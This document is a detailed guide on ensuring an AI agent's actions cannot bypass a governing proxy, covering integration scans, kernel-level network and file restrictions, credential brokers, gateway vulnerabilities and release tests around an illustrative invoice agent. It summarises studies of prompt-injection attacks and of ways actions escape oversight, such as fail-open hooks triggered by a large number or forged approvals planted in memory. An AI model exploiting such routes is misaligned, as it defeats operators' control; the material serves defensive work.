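That false-positive rate overstates how often the scanner raised a false alarm. The 1,140 sessions include some with a tampered server whose attack never took effect, and an approver would want a warning about such a server before it does any damage. The low detection rate is harder to excuse. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed the server's behaviour but not its list of tools, so no rule applied to that list could have caught them. Others used wording that the rules didn't match. A scanner that reads the server's source code might have found some of the 52, but King and colleagues didn't test one.

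Of the 4,047 sessions in the full collection, 2,068 (51%) had no tool server to scan. In those sessions, the researchers had put the attack in a file, a web page, the user's prompt, the agent's memory or a retrieved document. They chose the mix of attack locations, so the 51% isn't an estimate of how often real attacks avoid tool servers.

Four detectors that used evidence from the session itself caught between 73% and 98% of the 731 attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.6% to 7.3%. Three of them were trained on sessions from the same collection, and all four judge a session only after it has ended, which is too late to stop a payment. Falco, a widely used runtime tool that applies rules to operating-system events, flagged every session under its default rules, including the harmless ones.

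These results measure how well scans detect attacks, not how complete their inventories of integrations would be. A scanner could miss every attack hidden inside a tool server and still list every server correctly. That list would be enough for an approver who only wants to know which connections bypass the proxy.

The closest evidence on completeness comes from Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, who ran four inventory tools on the same 100 open-source agent projects. They counted the capabilities that each tool found, mainly tools, tool servers and skills:

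| Inventory tool | Capabilities found | Total entries in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 565 | 2,295 |
| Drako | 194 | 971 |
| Cisco AI BOM | 4 | 141 |
| Trusera | 0 | 3,615 |

Trusera's inventory was the longest but contained no capabilities, because the tool mostly lists models and software packages. An approver should therefore check what kinds of entry a tool can produce before drawing conclusions from the length of its output. The researchers built AgentFlow themselves, and they give no true total to compare with its count of 565.

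AgentFlow also flags places where untrusted text could reach a sensitive tool. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no such flags, and found nine missed risks. The main causes included custom wrappers around commands and tools that the program attaches while running. AgentFlow analyses Python programs built on agent frameworks, so its results may not carry over to an agent defined mainly by a harness's configuration files.

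### Whether a clean report does harm

One objection to scanning is that a clean report makes people careless. Tools that list the components of ordinary software have this problem. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) compared several and found that, when in doubt, most of them produced an empty list, which might mislead an inattentive reader. One tool, ORT, stopped with an error by default if it couldn't find certain expected files. The paper describes a drawback to that too, because a team without any list can't begin even a tentative review.

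Nian and colleagues argue for scanning early because, if nobody fixes a gap in an agent's records before release, it may later be impossible to establish who was responsible for an action. A more direct reason is that a scan can find a flaw before it causes a loss, as when the invoice agent's scan found a script that could pay any amount. AgentFlow also scans quickly, taking a median of 14 seconds per project and finishing 95% of projects within about 164 seconds.

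The reply seems stronger to me than the objection as long as the scan adds to other controls. If a team cancels its runtime tests because the scan found nothing, it may well be worse off than a team that never scanned. So the disagreement is mostly about what people do with a clean report, which the report's wording can influence. The report should list the files, formats and accounts that the scan covered and those it didn't. It should also label each integration as declared, loaded or observed, according to the evidence for it. *guardscope* similarly labels all of its results as self-reported and unverified when its independent kernel sensor is missing.

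### When to scan

The approver needs scans at several points, because some integrations and keys don't exist until a later stage:

- At each commit, scan the code, skills and settings. This is the cheapest time to fix a finding, because the developer still remembers the change. A commit scan would have caught the payment library when the developer first added the helper script.
- After each build, scan the finished image before anyone deploys it. This can catch keys that the pipeline inserted and packages that an installation script downloaded. Gorijala recommends blocking deployment if the scan finds a secret.
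- In the target environment, scan under the agent's own account once the harness has loaded its settings. This can catch inherited settings and configuration that arrives at start-up.
- After every change to tools or permissions, repeat whichever scans the change could affect. A new harness version counts as a change, and so does a new connector in a vendor's console or a key with wider powers.

The scan in the target environment can also test how the harness interprets its settings. For organisations that fix the set of tool servers in a managed file, Anthropic suggests checking on the machine that Claude Code lists only the servers the administrator supplied, and that an attempt to add another fails. The second check needs no real server, because Claude Code rejects the command before it contacts the address.

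Each environment needs its own scan. Gorijala found the same credentials in the test and production copies of several applications, and test environments usually have weaker access controls. If the invoice agent's test machine holds the real payment key, an agent on that machine can make real payments.

A commit or an upgrade can start a scan automatically, but the organisation's own pipeline won't detect when an outside company changes its tool server. The approver can repeat the scans at a fixed interval, perhaps weekly for an agent that makes payments. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) suggests monitoring the running system and comparing its behaviour with the declared inventory, which provides another trigger for a scan. If the invoice agent's machine connects to an address that isn't in the inventory, the approver should find out which program opened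 the connection and scan again.

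## Closing the routes that the scan finds

The scans of the invoice agent found five uncontrolled integrations, a finance server that responds directly to the agent, and four keys that still work. Kodathala proposes three remedies for such findings, from weakest to strongest: a configuration check, a locked-down network and a credential broker. That order suits payments, but for confidential data, locking down the network matters more than the broker because an agent can send a file to an outside website without a key.

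### A check on the configuration

aiAuthZ comes with a command-line program that reads the configuration files of common harnesses. If the gateway is registered but an overlapping shell, file or web tool is still switched on, the program exits with an error, which stops an automated build. Kodathala tried it on two configurations. It passed the locked-down one and failed the one with overlapping tools, which shows that the check works but not how often it would miss something.

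The check takes almost no effort and catches a likely mistake, such as a developer switching the shell back on to debug a problem and forgetting to switch it off. Kodathala therefore recommends running it on every build instead of once at setup. But it doesn't cover a direct route in code, like the payment library in the helper script. It also has no effect on the running machine, so if the agent's account can write to the harness's settings, the agent could switch the shell back on after the check has passed.

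The larger drawback of removing the shell is losing what the agent does with it. The invoice agent uses its shell to unpack attachments and run the month-end script, and a developer could write a narrow tool for each task. A coding agent can do little without a shell, so its deployer needs a fix that leaves the shell enabled.

### A proxy setting and a network rule

An operator can configure programs to send their web traffic through a proxy by putting the proxy's address in an environment variable. Many libraries read that variable and use the proxy, but nothing forces a program to do so. A library that doesn't read the variable connects directly, as does a script that clears it, and the setting usually has no effect on traffic other than web requests. The direct connection succeeds, so no error reveals the problem.

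A network rule is enforced by the operating system or a router rather than by the process itself. Either one refuses any connection to a destination that isn't on an approved list. An ordinary process doesn't have permission to edit that list, whatever the model has decided or read. But an agent that runs with administrator rights over its own network could remove the rule.

Using both makes sense because the setting specifies where programs should connect, and the rule causes an error if they try to connect anywhere else.

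aiAuthZ's second remedy puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with none of the host machine's files mounted. The helper script's direct payment would then fail even with a valid key. The agent could still affect programs inside its own container and send data out through a tool that the gateway permits, such as the mailbox.

Everything else the agent needs from outside must also go through the gateway, including package downloads and requests to a hosted model. An operator could instead allow direct connections to the model provider's address, but a rule based on addresses can't distinguish the harness's requests to the provider from a script's. A gateway that carries the model traffic can inspect those requests, but it then also holds the provider's key.

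A deployer of aiAuthZ would also have to change how the gateway works. By default it only returns a verdict and leaves the harness to carry out the action, which a harness on a locked network can't do. The gateway has an optional mode that forwards permitted calls itself, and both the locked network and the broker need this mode or something similar. Kodathala reports no experiment in which an agent tried to get around the locked network or the broker.

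### From developer discipline to kernel rules

*Stop Means Stop*, from July 2026, tested network rules with real agent frameworks, but it is mainly about a fault in approval steps. Five of the six frameworks it examined can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the run, and an action issued in parallel went ahead. If the invoice agent's harness had this fault, a payment could go out while staff were still deciding whether to approve it. Live models triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs, but it didn't appear on more natural customer-service tasks, where they made their changes one at a time.

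The paper's repair is an external gate, SoundGate, which holds each action until someone has approved or rejected it. SoundGate blocked every violation that the study had measured, at a cost of about a millisecond per write. It can do this only for actions submitted to it, so the paper sets out a ladder of ways to make sure that they are:

| Method | Who or what enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
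|---|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | The developer | Tools that the developer wrapped | Any tool that the developer forgot |
| A linter, which checks source code for mistakes | Best-effort analysis | Direct calls to known tool functions outside the wrapper | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other people's packages |
| An isolated network namespace, which gives a process its own private network | The kernel's routing | All network traffic from the process | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
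| eBPF rules, small programs loaded into the kernel | The kernel, at each connection or message | Traffic to any address except the gate's | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| seccomp and Landlock, which restrict system calls and file paths | The kernel | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Any channel that the operator leaves out |

If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool can still act without anyone noticing. With a kernel rule in place, the unwrapped tool gets an error on its first outside connection, and the team notices that it is broken. A broken tool is inconvenient, but much better than an unrecorded payment.

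To test the network namespace, *Stop Means Stop* ran five Python frameworks on a private network where they could reach only the gate. SoundGate's repairs still worked in all five, and an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect outside the network failed. The eBPF rules refused IPv4 and IPv6 connections to any address other than the gate's. They also refused connectionless messages, the kind of traffic that ActPlane missed in the *guardscope* experiment.

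The remaining tests covered routes that don't use the network. An unwrapped tool tried to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without seccomp and failed with it. Landlock then allowed approved writes to one working folder and refused writes elsewhere.

These tests show that each mechanism works in a few chosen cases, but not how often agents would escape. The frameworks also followed scripted plans, so they needed no connection to a model provider. A production network would have to allow one.

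*Stop Means Stop* recommends eBPF where the kernel supports it, because it needs no change to the network's layout. A namespace suits a process that needs no other network access. The paper recommends using wrappers and a linter only where the operating system can't enforce a rule, and adding seccomp wherever a tool could do damage without the network.

### Checking system calls as well as destinations

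A rule that allows only certain destinations does not restrict what a program sends to them or what it does to local files. AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, 2026) addresses both problems for coding agents by intercepting system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out.

AgentBouncer controls network traffic in two layers. The kernel permits connections only to the machine itself and to AgentBouncer's proxy, and the proxy decrypts each web request to read its address and contents. Without the proxy, AgentBouncer could check only where a connection goes, as ActPlane does. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence without access to the full web address or contents, classified the attacker's connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with two for AgentBouncer.

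A fixed list of 60 permissions settles most decisions, and a cache reuses earlier ones. A language model decides the rest, based on whether the action is safe and necessary for the task. Tasks required an average of 28,167 decisions each, and the model made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every decision to the model would take about 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

AgentBouncer was tested on 340 attacks while the agent tried to fix real software faults. The attacks combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing each one: an instruction in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository.

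| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer with its fixed list only | 0% | 8.24% |

The full system added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per ordinary task. Most of the 36 attacks that still succeeded were single steps that don't look harmful alone, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

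The fixed list in the last row allowed no writes to the repository, and a coding agent can't fix much without them, so the result doesn't rule out fixed lists in general. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The invoice agent fits that description well because it saves invoices to one folder and calls a known set of tools, so the team could write a list for it and leave no decision to a model. The €5,000 rule would still belong in the gateway, where the amount is visible.

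AgentBouncer allows connections within the machine on the grounds that they can't carry data out. That holds only if every program listening on the machine is under the same control. A local program that forwards requests to other systems would reopen the route, so the approver should check for one before copying this rule.

### Keeping keys off the agent's machine

With a credential broker, a bypass may still reach its target but has no authority to use there. The invoice agent would pay a supplier like this:

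1. The harness asks the gateway for a payment and gives the name of a key, without having the key itself.
2. The gateway checks the caller, the supplier and the amount.
3. If the policy allows the payment, the gateway replaces the name with the real key and sends the request to the provider.
4. The gateway passes the provider's answer back to the harness.

The agent then has no key to use in a direct request, paste into an email or write to a log, provided the team has revoked every earlier key the agent could read.

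Kodathala writes that the agent's machine then holds no long-lived credentials. That is slightly too strong, because the harness still needs a token to identify itself to the gateway, and a shell may be able to read it. The risk is smaller because the gateway still applies its policy to any call made with that token.

A broker can't prevent a permitted payment to the wrong supplier or block access to a target that needs no key. It may also return a key to the agent if a provider repeats the key in its response and the gateway doesn't remove it. Each provider needs its own setup, since some require a key in a header and others require a signature over the whole request. All payments also stop if the gateway stops working.

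### When the gateway holds every key

The main drawback of a broker is that anyone who takes over the gateway can use all of its keys. Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. In 2026 attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM, BerriAI's open-source gateway, which mainly routes requests to model providers but can also connect agents to tool servers. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that a single gateway of this kind can hold the keys for every model provider it uses, along with cloud permissions and connections to internal services.

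CVE-2026-59822 let callers reach the tools behind a LiteLLM gateway without a valid key. According to MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, when a key check failed, versions before 1.84.0 could substitute an empty identity and let the request continue. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz confirmed the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways on the public internet.

On 9 July CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" in an assessment included in MITRE's record. On 2 September, Corgea reports, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. CISA's alert, reproduced by Viry.cz, cites evidence of active exploitation. Wiz also saw attackers use the flaw against its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. In the requests Wiz describes, the attackers asked for a list of available models, which is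 evidence of probing but doesn't show that anyone used the tools behind a real company's gateway.

Attackers could have accessed some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February and found 294 (9.6%) that accepted the default master key printed in the product's documentation. Of those, 191 required no authentication.

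Attackers also tampered with the software itself. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes LiteLLM releases that collected API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from any machine that ran them. Kodathala cites an estimate of 47,000 downloads in the three hours such releases were available. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages again in October, this time after compromising developers' GitHub tokens. A team that installed only releases it had already checked, and identified them by cryptographic hash, would probably have avoided both attacks.

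CISA added other LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue during the year. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes one in the code that checks keys, which attackers exploited within days of its publication. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) reports another addition on 18 November. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws, including that one, through which an ordinary user could become an administrator and run code on the gateway. Obsidian Security also showed that a compromised gateway can insert tool calls into what an agent receives, so the damage can spread to the agents that rely on the gateway.

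Anyone who can run code as the broker can probably get the real key, even if it is never stored in a file, because the broker has to load the key into memory to use it. Wiz saw attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program.

LiteLLM's record doesn't show that every broker is this exposed, because it is only one product, and a popular product attracts more attackers and researchers than most. Many of the gateways in Wiz's scan were also open to the whole internet, whereas the invoice agent's gateway would be on an internal network. The internal network offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent is on it too.

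The alternative is to leave keys on every agent's machine, which has its own risk. Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its keys. The company should expect to lose one agent's keys a year. If it moves them all to a broker with a 2% chance of compromise, the expected loss falls to 0.4 agents' keys a year, but there is now a 2% chance of losing all 20 at once. If it uses four separate brokers, each with the same 2% risk, the expected loss stays at 0.4. The chance of at least one break-in rises to about 8%, but each break-in exposes only five agents. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

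For the invoice agent, a broker still looks like the better choice, because it keeps the payment key out of the shell's reach. The payment key should have its own broker, separate from the exchange-rate key and other low-value keys, and that broker should permit only what the payment tool needs. Wiz advises giving a gateway narrow cloud permissions, blocking its outgoing traffic where possible, and protecting every connected tool server as if it were on the public internet.

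### Local tool servers behind the gateway

Calls to a local tool server still bypass the gateway after the team locks the network and hides the keys. To govern those calls, the team has to route them through the gateway. Rerouting is weaker than locking the network because it adds a governed route without closing the direct one. If the server's program stays on the agent's machine, the agent can start another copy from the shell, so the team should remove the program after rerouting the calls.

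The obvious way to close this route is to have the gateway start the local server itself, which LiteLLM can do. But according to The Hacker News (2026), an administrator who can register a local server can then make the gateway run any program. This is a deliberate feature, so security updates don't remove it. The same part of LiteLLM also had a vulnerability, CVE-2026-42271, in a function for testing a server's configuration before saving it. Wiz saw attackers exploit this vulnerability to install cryptocurrency miners.

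A gateway that starts local servers runs other people's code beside the company's keys. It's safer to run each server in its own container and register it with the gateway as a networked server, so that the gateway exchanges messages with the server but never starts it. This gives the team one more service to maintain, and any files the server needs must be sent over the network. Only calls to the server pass through the gateway, and a malicious package inside the container can still misuse any access the container has.

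### Tool servers that accept only the gateway

A tool server can refuse every client except the gateway by completing a connection only if the client proves that it holds the gateway's private key. *Mandato* relies on this arrangement to keep its log complete. Kodathala mentions SPIFFE, an established system that gives programs short-lived identities, so a stolen identity soon expires.

This measure stops direct calls to the server from any machine, even if the caller has a valid API key. A network rule on the agent's machine doesn't stop calls from a colleague's laptop or a forgotten test machine. For servers that the organisation runs itself, this measure is probably as strong as a broker, and the two work well together.

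Checking callers' identities at the server doesn't protect what is behind it, such as the payment provider, unless the provider also offers a way to check who is calling. The gateway's private key has to be on a machine that the agent can't read, which rules out running the gateway under the agent's account. Someone also has to issue and renew the identities, because the server rejects any call made with an expired one. Other legitimate clients, such as a reporting tool that reads the ledger, need their own identities.

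### Remedies for the invoice agent

The table gives a choice for each of the five uncontrolled integrations (illustrative, like the agent).

| Integration | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment library in the helper script | Delete the direct call, reissue failed payments through the gateway's payment tool, and keep the new key in a separate broker | The provider accepts any valid key, so the direct route stays usable for as long as the agent can read one |
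| Built-in shell | Switch it off, add a narrow tool for unpacking attachments, and fail the build if the shell returns | The agent has only two uses for it, and both have replacements |
| Nightly job | Point it at the gateway, give it a fixed list of tool servers, and make the bank server accept only the gateway | An old settings file could come back from a backup, and the bank server would then refuse it |
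| Tax-number lookup | Fix its version, run it in its own container and register it with the gateway | It needs the internet, which the agent's locked network would cut off |
| Text recognition | Keep the exception, and use kernel rules to block its network access and limit it to the invoice folder | It needs only one folder, and moving it would send every invoice across the network for little benefit |

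The agent's machine still needs the network rule after these changes. A plug-in can start a program without the shell, and a developer may later add an unregistered library. The configuration check might miss the program or the library, but the network rule would stop either from reaching an outside address.

The finance server was already registered with the gateway, so it isn't in the table, but it needs the same change as the bank server.

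The team should move each integration to the gateway before closing its direct route. If it locks the network first, the nightly job will fail at 2 a.m. and nobody will match that day's payments. Some firewalls can log what a new rule would block without blocking it, which helps the team find connections that the scan missed. For this agent, the logging trial has to include a month end, because the helper script may run only then.

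## Testing that no action goes around the proxy

The invoice agent's team has now moved its integrations to the gateway, locked the network and replaced the payment key. Each change should close a route, but a firewall rule can contain a typing mistake, and someone may have missed a second key. The release test tries the routes on the running system, in four steps:

1. Send the proxy a call that it must refuse, and confirm that it does.
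2. Attempt a harmless direct call with the permissions that the agent really has.
3. Stop the proxy, and confirm that the protected actions stop too.
4. Compare the proxy's log with the records of the services that the agent acts on.

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, proposes the last three tests for a gate that releases an agent's action only if it matches an approval signed earlier. These are acceptance tests for a future deployment, and Wang reports no results from them. Wang also acknowledges that any program with the research version's access token could forge the receipt that the receiving service checks. The second test would therefore fail wherever the agent can read that token.

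### A call that the proxy must refuse

The team has the harness request a payment of €5,001 that nobody has approved. The payee is another of the company's bank accounts, so the test does little harm if the proxy lets the payment through. The team then checks that the harness received an error, that the proxy logged the refusal and the rule that caused it, and that the provider has no record of the request.

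The provider's record matters because some gateways can run in an observation mode, where they log the decision they would have made but let every call proceed. The log would then contain a refusal even though the money had moved. Wang points out that a trial in this mode can reveal missing integrations but can't show that the gateway blocks anything.

A refusal can also come from a fault, such as an expired certificate, that makes the proxy refuse everything. The team therefore sends a second payment, of €4,999, to the same account and checks that it succeeds.

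### Direct calls with the agent's permissions

In the second step, the team tries to reach each target without the proxy. Wang says the call should come from the agent's "actual credential context", which for the invoice agent means its own account, on its own machine, with whatever keys it can read there. A test run from a developer's laptop uses the laptop's firewall and the developer's keys, so it doesn't show what the agent can reach.

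A request for the name on the provider's account is harmless enough to use for this test. If the connection opens but the provider rejects the credentials, the approver should still record an open route. This test needs a control too, because the connection also fails if the address is misspelt. For the control, the team can send the same request from a machine that is allowed to connect.

The payment provider is only one of the things an agent can act on. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) groups them into seven families and gives a negative check for each. The table adapts the families and checks to the invoice agent (the last column is illustrative).

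| Family | What the check should establish | Harmless test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Direct file access can't avoid the gate | Try to write an empty file outside the invoice folder |
| Shell and processes | Command text from an untrusted source does not run | Put a command that prints the date in a test invoice, and confirm that no process starts |
| Network and APIs | Any other client needs the same permission | Ask the payment provider for the account name with an ordinary web client |
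| Code repositories | An approved change can't be reused on another version | Confirm that the agent's account can't write to the repository that holds its settings |
| Memory and stored state | Old or unlabelled content carries no authority | Put a false approval in yesterday's summary, and confirm that the proxy ignores it |
| Other agents and bots | Text passed onward still counts as untrusted | Have the agent post "approved" in the chat channel, and confirm that the €5,000 rule doesn't accept it |
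| Packages and build systems | Programs that run during installation need their own authorisation | Try to install an empty test package |

Some of these rows test whether untrusted text can gain authority rather than whether a call can avoid the proxy. Those tests are still worth running because an agent that can forge an approval doesn't need to bypass the proxy.

Santos-Grueiro's main result is that no unauthorised action got past the gate in 400 code-agent episodes. This result covers only actions that reached the gate, and the paper makes no claim about routes left outside it.

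### Stopping the proxy

The team now stops the proxy and gives the agent ordinary work, such as an invoice to pay and a supplier's address to correct. The team also starts the other programs that act for the agent, including the nightly job, because Wang requires that alternate workers can't carry out a protected action either. The provider should record nothing until the proxy is running again.

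A direct call tests only a route that somebody has thought of. Taking the proxy down can also reveal unknown routes, because if a payment still goes through, the agent has a route that doesn't depend on the proxy.

A developer may have added that route deliberately, for example as a fallback that calls the provider directly after several failed attempts so that payments still go through during an outage. Wang warns about this kind of fail-open fallback inside ordinary retry logic, but accepts an emergency path if it requires separate authority, has a limited scope and leaves a record. The team should keep the proxy down for longer than the harness's longest retry period to expose any hidden fallback.

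A proxy can also fail while it is still running, so the team should repeat the test with the policy engine unreachable, and again with it responding too slowly. *Governed MCP* describes a gateway that denies all tool calls when the language model that judges them is unavailable. That is the right choice for payments, but a team might reasonably let exchange-rate lookups continue, as long as it has recorded that choice.

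### Matching the proxy's log with the provider's

These three steps may take an afternoon, so they can miss a route that the agent uses only at night or at the end of the month. The team therefore lets the agent work from 20 to 31 October, with staff watching its payments, and then asks the payment provider for every request it received. The provider recorded 1,000 requests, while the proxy had forwarded 988. (These figures are illustrative, like the rest of the example.)

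The team matches the two lists record by record, using a reference that the proxy adds to each request and the provider stores. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the proxy had also logged 12 requests that never reached the provider, both totals would have been 1,000 and the team would have missed the 12 that bypassed the proxy.

Matching by time is unreliable when tasks overlap. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a related result in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Two different attributions of actions to a user's delegated tasks can fit exactly the same ordinary logs, so a system has to record which task an action belongs to when the action happens.

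Each pair of records falls into one of five cases:

| Proxy's log | Provider's records | Probable explanation | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Present | An ordinary request, if the supplier and amount agree | None |
| Allowed | Absent | The request got lost, or the proxy crashed before sending it | Needs an explanation |
| Refused | Absent | The refusal worked | None |
| Refused | Present | The proxy was only observing, or another route carried the request | Blocks release |
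| No entry | Present | A bypass, or another legitimate client of the same account | Blocks release until explained |

Wang deliberately produced the second case by killing a program after it had logged permission for an upload but before it sent the file. The log then contained a permission with no matching upload. A retry can instead leave two records at the provider for one decision.

All 12 unmatched requests came from the nightly job. They arrived just after 2 a.m., one each night, and used an old key for the payment provider. The team had moved the job to the gateway on the agent's machine, but the scheduler also starts a copy on a standby machine that nobody had listed, and that copy has an old settings file containing the key. The direct calls in the second step didn't reveal this because the team made them from the agent's machine, where the network rule worked.

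The 12 requests only retrieved lists of recent payments, but the old key can also make payments, so the approver refuses to approve the release. The team revokes the key, removes the standby copy, scans the standby machine and repeats the whole test. In the second trial, from 20 November to 1 December, the provider records 1,040 requests, and each one matches an allowed request in the proxy's log.

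The first comparison might easily have missed the problem if the team had asked only for requests made with the new key, because the provider's list would then have contained 988 requests and matched the proxy's log. The comparison also relied on the provider logging reads as well as payments. Where a service logs only changes, the approver should mark reads as unknown. The firewall's log can partly fill this gap because it lists the connections.

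Even a perfect match does not rule out bypasses. With no bypasses among n requests, the Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, has an upper 95% limit of z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 1,040 requests, the limit is 0.37%. The agent makes about 87 requests a day, so the result is still consistent with a bypass about every three days.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but the nightly job bypassed the proxy on a schedule. Wang uses the same interval for ZeroGate's test cases and warns that it is only a rough description when the cases are similar. The trial period therefore has to include the agent's rare tasks, and running more ordinary requests can't replace them.

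### Calls that reach a control and get no decision

guardscope examined whether a control is on an action's path. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, assumes that it is and tests what happens there. Shaw built Oathpost, a system that can check an agent's action at any of four points:

- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- an MCP gateway
- a proxy for the agent's web traffic
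- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call

All four points send a description of the action to the same decision service, which applies one policy. Shaw sent 1,540 test actions through the wrapper and repeated each one at any of the other three points that could carry it. The decision and the reasons for it matched in all 1,865 comparisons, and the audit log contained exactly one matching entry for each call.

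The exception was five actions that the hook never sent to the decision service because their arguments included a very large whole number. The hook first measures the size of the arguments by writing them out with a library that accepts whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, about nine quadrillion. If the library returns an error, the hook treats the arguments as too large and stops. The decision service could handle these numbers, and it refused the same calls when they arrived from the other three points.

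In a fail-closed session, the hook then refused the call but recorded no decision. In a fail-open session, it returned no verdict and only added one to a counter of missing decisions, so the coding agent's own permission rules would determine whether the call ran. Fail-open is Oathpost's default, even for agents whose policy is supposed to be enforced. An agent could therefore escape the policy by adding one large number to a call. Shaw tested the hook without a real coding agent, so the study doesn't show how often such a call would run.

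An agent could trigger a fault like this by accident. If the invoice agent's proxy had the same flaw, sending a 17-digit payment reference as a number would trigger it. The team should therefore repeat the first step with unusual values, such as a very long reference or an empty supplier name, and check that each one produces a logged decision. Shaw suggests looking first at checks that run before the decision service, because they contain their own assumptions about what the service will accept.

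A call can also get a decision without being checked against a relevant rule. Oathpost's policy can restrict an agent to a list of destinations, but an MCP gateway passes on a call's destination only if someone has configured one for that tool. If the destination is missing, Oathpost marks the restriction "not applicable" and allows the call. An operator would see a decision in the log for every call, even though the policy hadn't restricted where the calls went.

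In Shaw's tests, 1,195 of the 1,540 actions could not go through the MCP gateway, but the test set-up, not the gateway, caused 878 of those failures. An approver should ask for a negative test of each important rule at every point that is meant to enforce it.

The content of the log entry also needs checking. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests, the outcome changed in only 120 of 217 cases. The other 97 were found only by comparing the request the decision service received with the original. In the invoice agent's first test, the log must therefore contain the amount, €5,001, because a proxy that never received it might have refused the payment for another reason.

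On one laptop, the median decision took 39.5 ms in the wrapper, 43.9 ms in the hook, 54.7 ms in the web proxy and 91.8 ms in the MCP gateway. People paying invoices wouldn't notice a tenth of a second, but the delay matters if the harness stops waiting before the decision arrives. A tenth of the MCP gateway's decisions took longer than 113.8 ms. If a harness waited 100 ms and then let the call through, more than one in ten of the gateway's calls would proceed without a decision.

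Shaw tested only Oathpost, so the results don't show that other products have these faults.

### Wording a coverage claim

The wording of a coverage claim matters because not every unmediated path needs a decision. *Governed MCP* withdrew its "100% mediated" claim after a recount found 16 of 59 paths unmediated. Ten of the 16 need no decision because they only read descriptive information or touch nothing protected. The other six reach protected resources and include functions for fetching data and sending messages.

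The same count supports three different percentages:

- 73% of all 59 paths
- 88% of the 49 paths that need a decision
- 100% of the 35 such paths that belong to registered tools or to the interface for agents' sandboxed code, since all six gaps are in another group, the system calls

The last figure is accurate, but reporting it alone would hide every known gap. *Governed MCP* now names the six functions, limits its claim to the two groups that the count supports, and dates the measurement to a single system start on 5 July 2026. It also lists what the count leaves out, such as attacks on the kernel itself. This is far more useful than the original claim. However, the paper still describes the sandbox interface in one sentence as the agent's only legal way out, which is hard to reconcile with a count of agent paths that includes 21 system calls.

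The invoice agent's team could make a similar mistake by reporting its first trial as 98.8% coverage. Coverage is the share of possible actions that go through the proxy, and 98.8% was only the share of traffic that did. The other 1.2% came from a job with a key that allowed payments of any amount.

A coverage claim should list anything untested as unknown. Mishra and Sharad give the same advice for systems that only partly use a gateway, and add that a missing log entry is evidence that no call was made only where all calls have to go through the gateway. To detect a bypass, they suggest investigating any tool on the agent's declared list that produces no log entries while the agent is working. This check would catch a tool that never uses the gateway, but it would have missed the nightly job, because the payment tool had produced 988 entries.

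After its second trial, the invoice agent's team might write:

- Scope: payments by the invoice agent and its nightly job, from the production machine, with the current versions of the harness, proxy and policy.
- Result: from 20 November to 1 December 2026, all 1,040 requests in the payment provider's records matched an allowed request in the proxy's log.
- Outside the proxy: text recognition, under an exception that expires in 90 days.
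- Unknown: reads from the mailbox, which the mail provider doesn't log, and messages between programs on the agent's machine.
- Date: 2 December 2026. The claim lapses if anyone changes the agent's tools, permissions or software versions.

### Accepting or rejecting the evidence

The approver may not have run the tests, so the records must be complete and clear enough for them to judge the results without asking the people who made the records. The criteria below build on Wang's conditions for going ahead, adapted to the invoice agent.

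| Evidence | Accept if | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Refused call | The harness, the proxy's log and the provider's records agree, and the control payment succeeded | The proxy was only observing, or nobody checked the provider |
| Direct calls | The team made them with the agent's permissions, from every machine that runs the agent or its jobs | They used a developer's account, or left out a family of targets without giving a reason |
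| Stopped proxy | No protected action took effect, whether the proxy was stopped, slow or cut off from its policy engine | One did, other than through a recorded emergency path |
| Log comparison | It covers every key on the account, over a period that the team fixed in advance and that includes a month end | Any request at the provider remains unexplained |
| Coverage claim | It gives the scope, the unknown routes and a date | It gives a percentage without saying of what, or an unknown route could move money |

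Wang treats a single unexplained bypass as enough to stop a release, and says that finding none doesn't prove the system safe. Even if 988 of 1,000 requests behaved correctly, nobody knows what the program that sent the other 12 can do until someone has traced them.

It also helps to agree on the criteria before the trial starts, because a team that has already seen 12 harmless-looking requests will be tempted to decide that read-only requests don't count.

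Wang suggests responding to a failed test by releasing a smaller system instead of relaxing the criteria. If the team had been unable to fix the nightly job in time, it could have switched the job off on both machines, revoked the key and had staff match payments to bank statements by hand. The approver would still need new tests for the smaller system, because the earlier results came from a different one.
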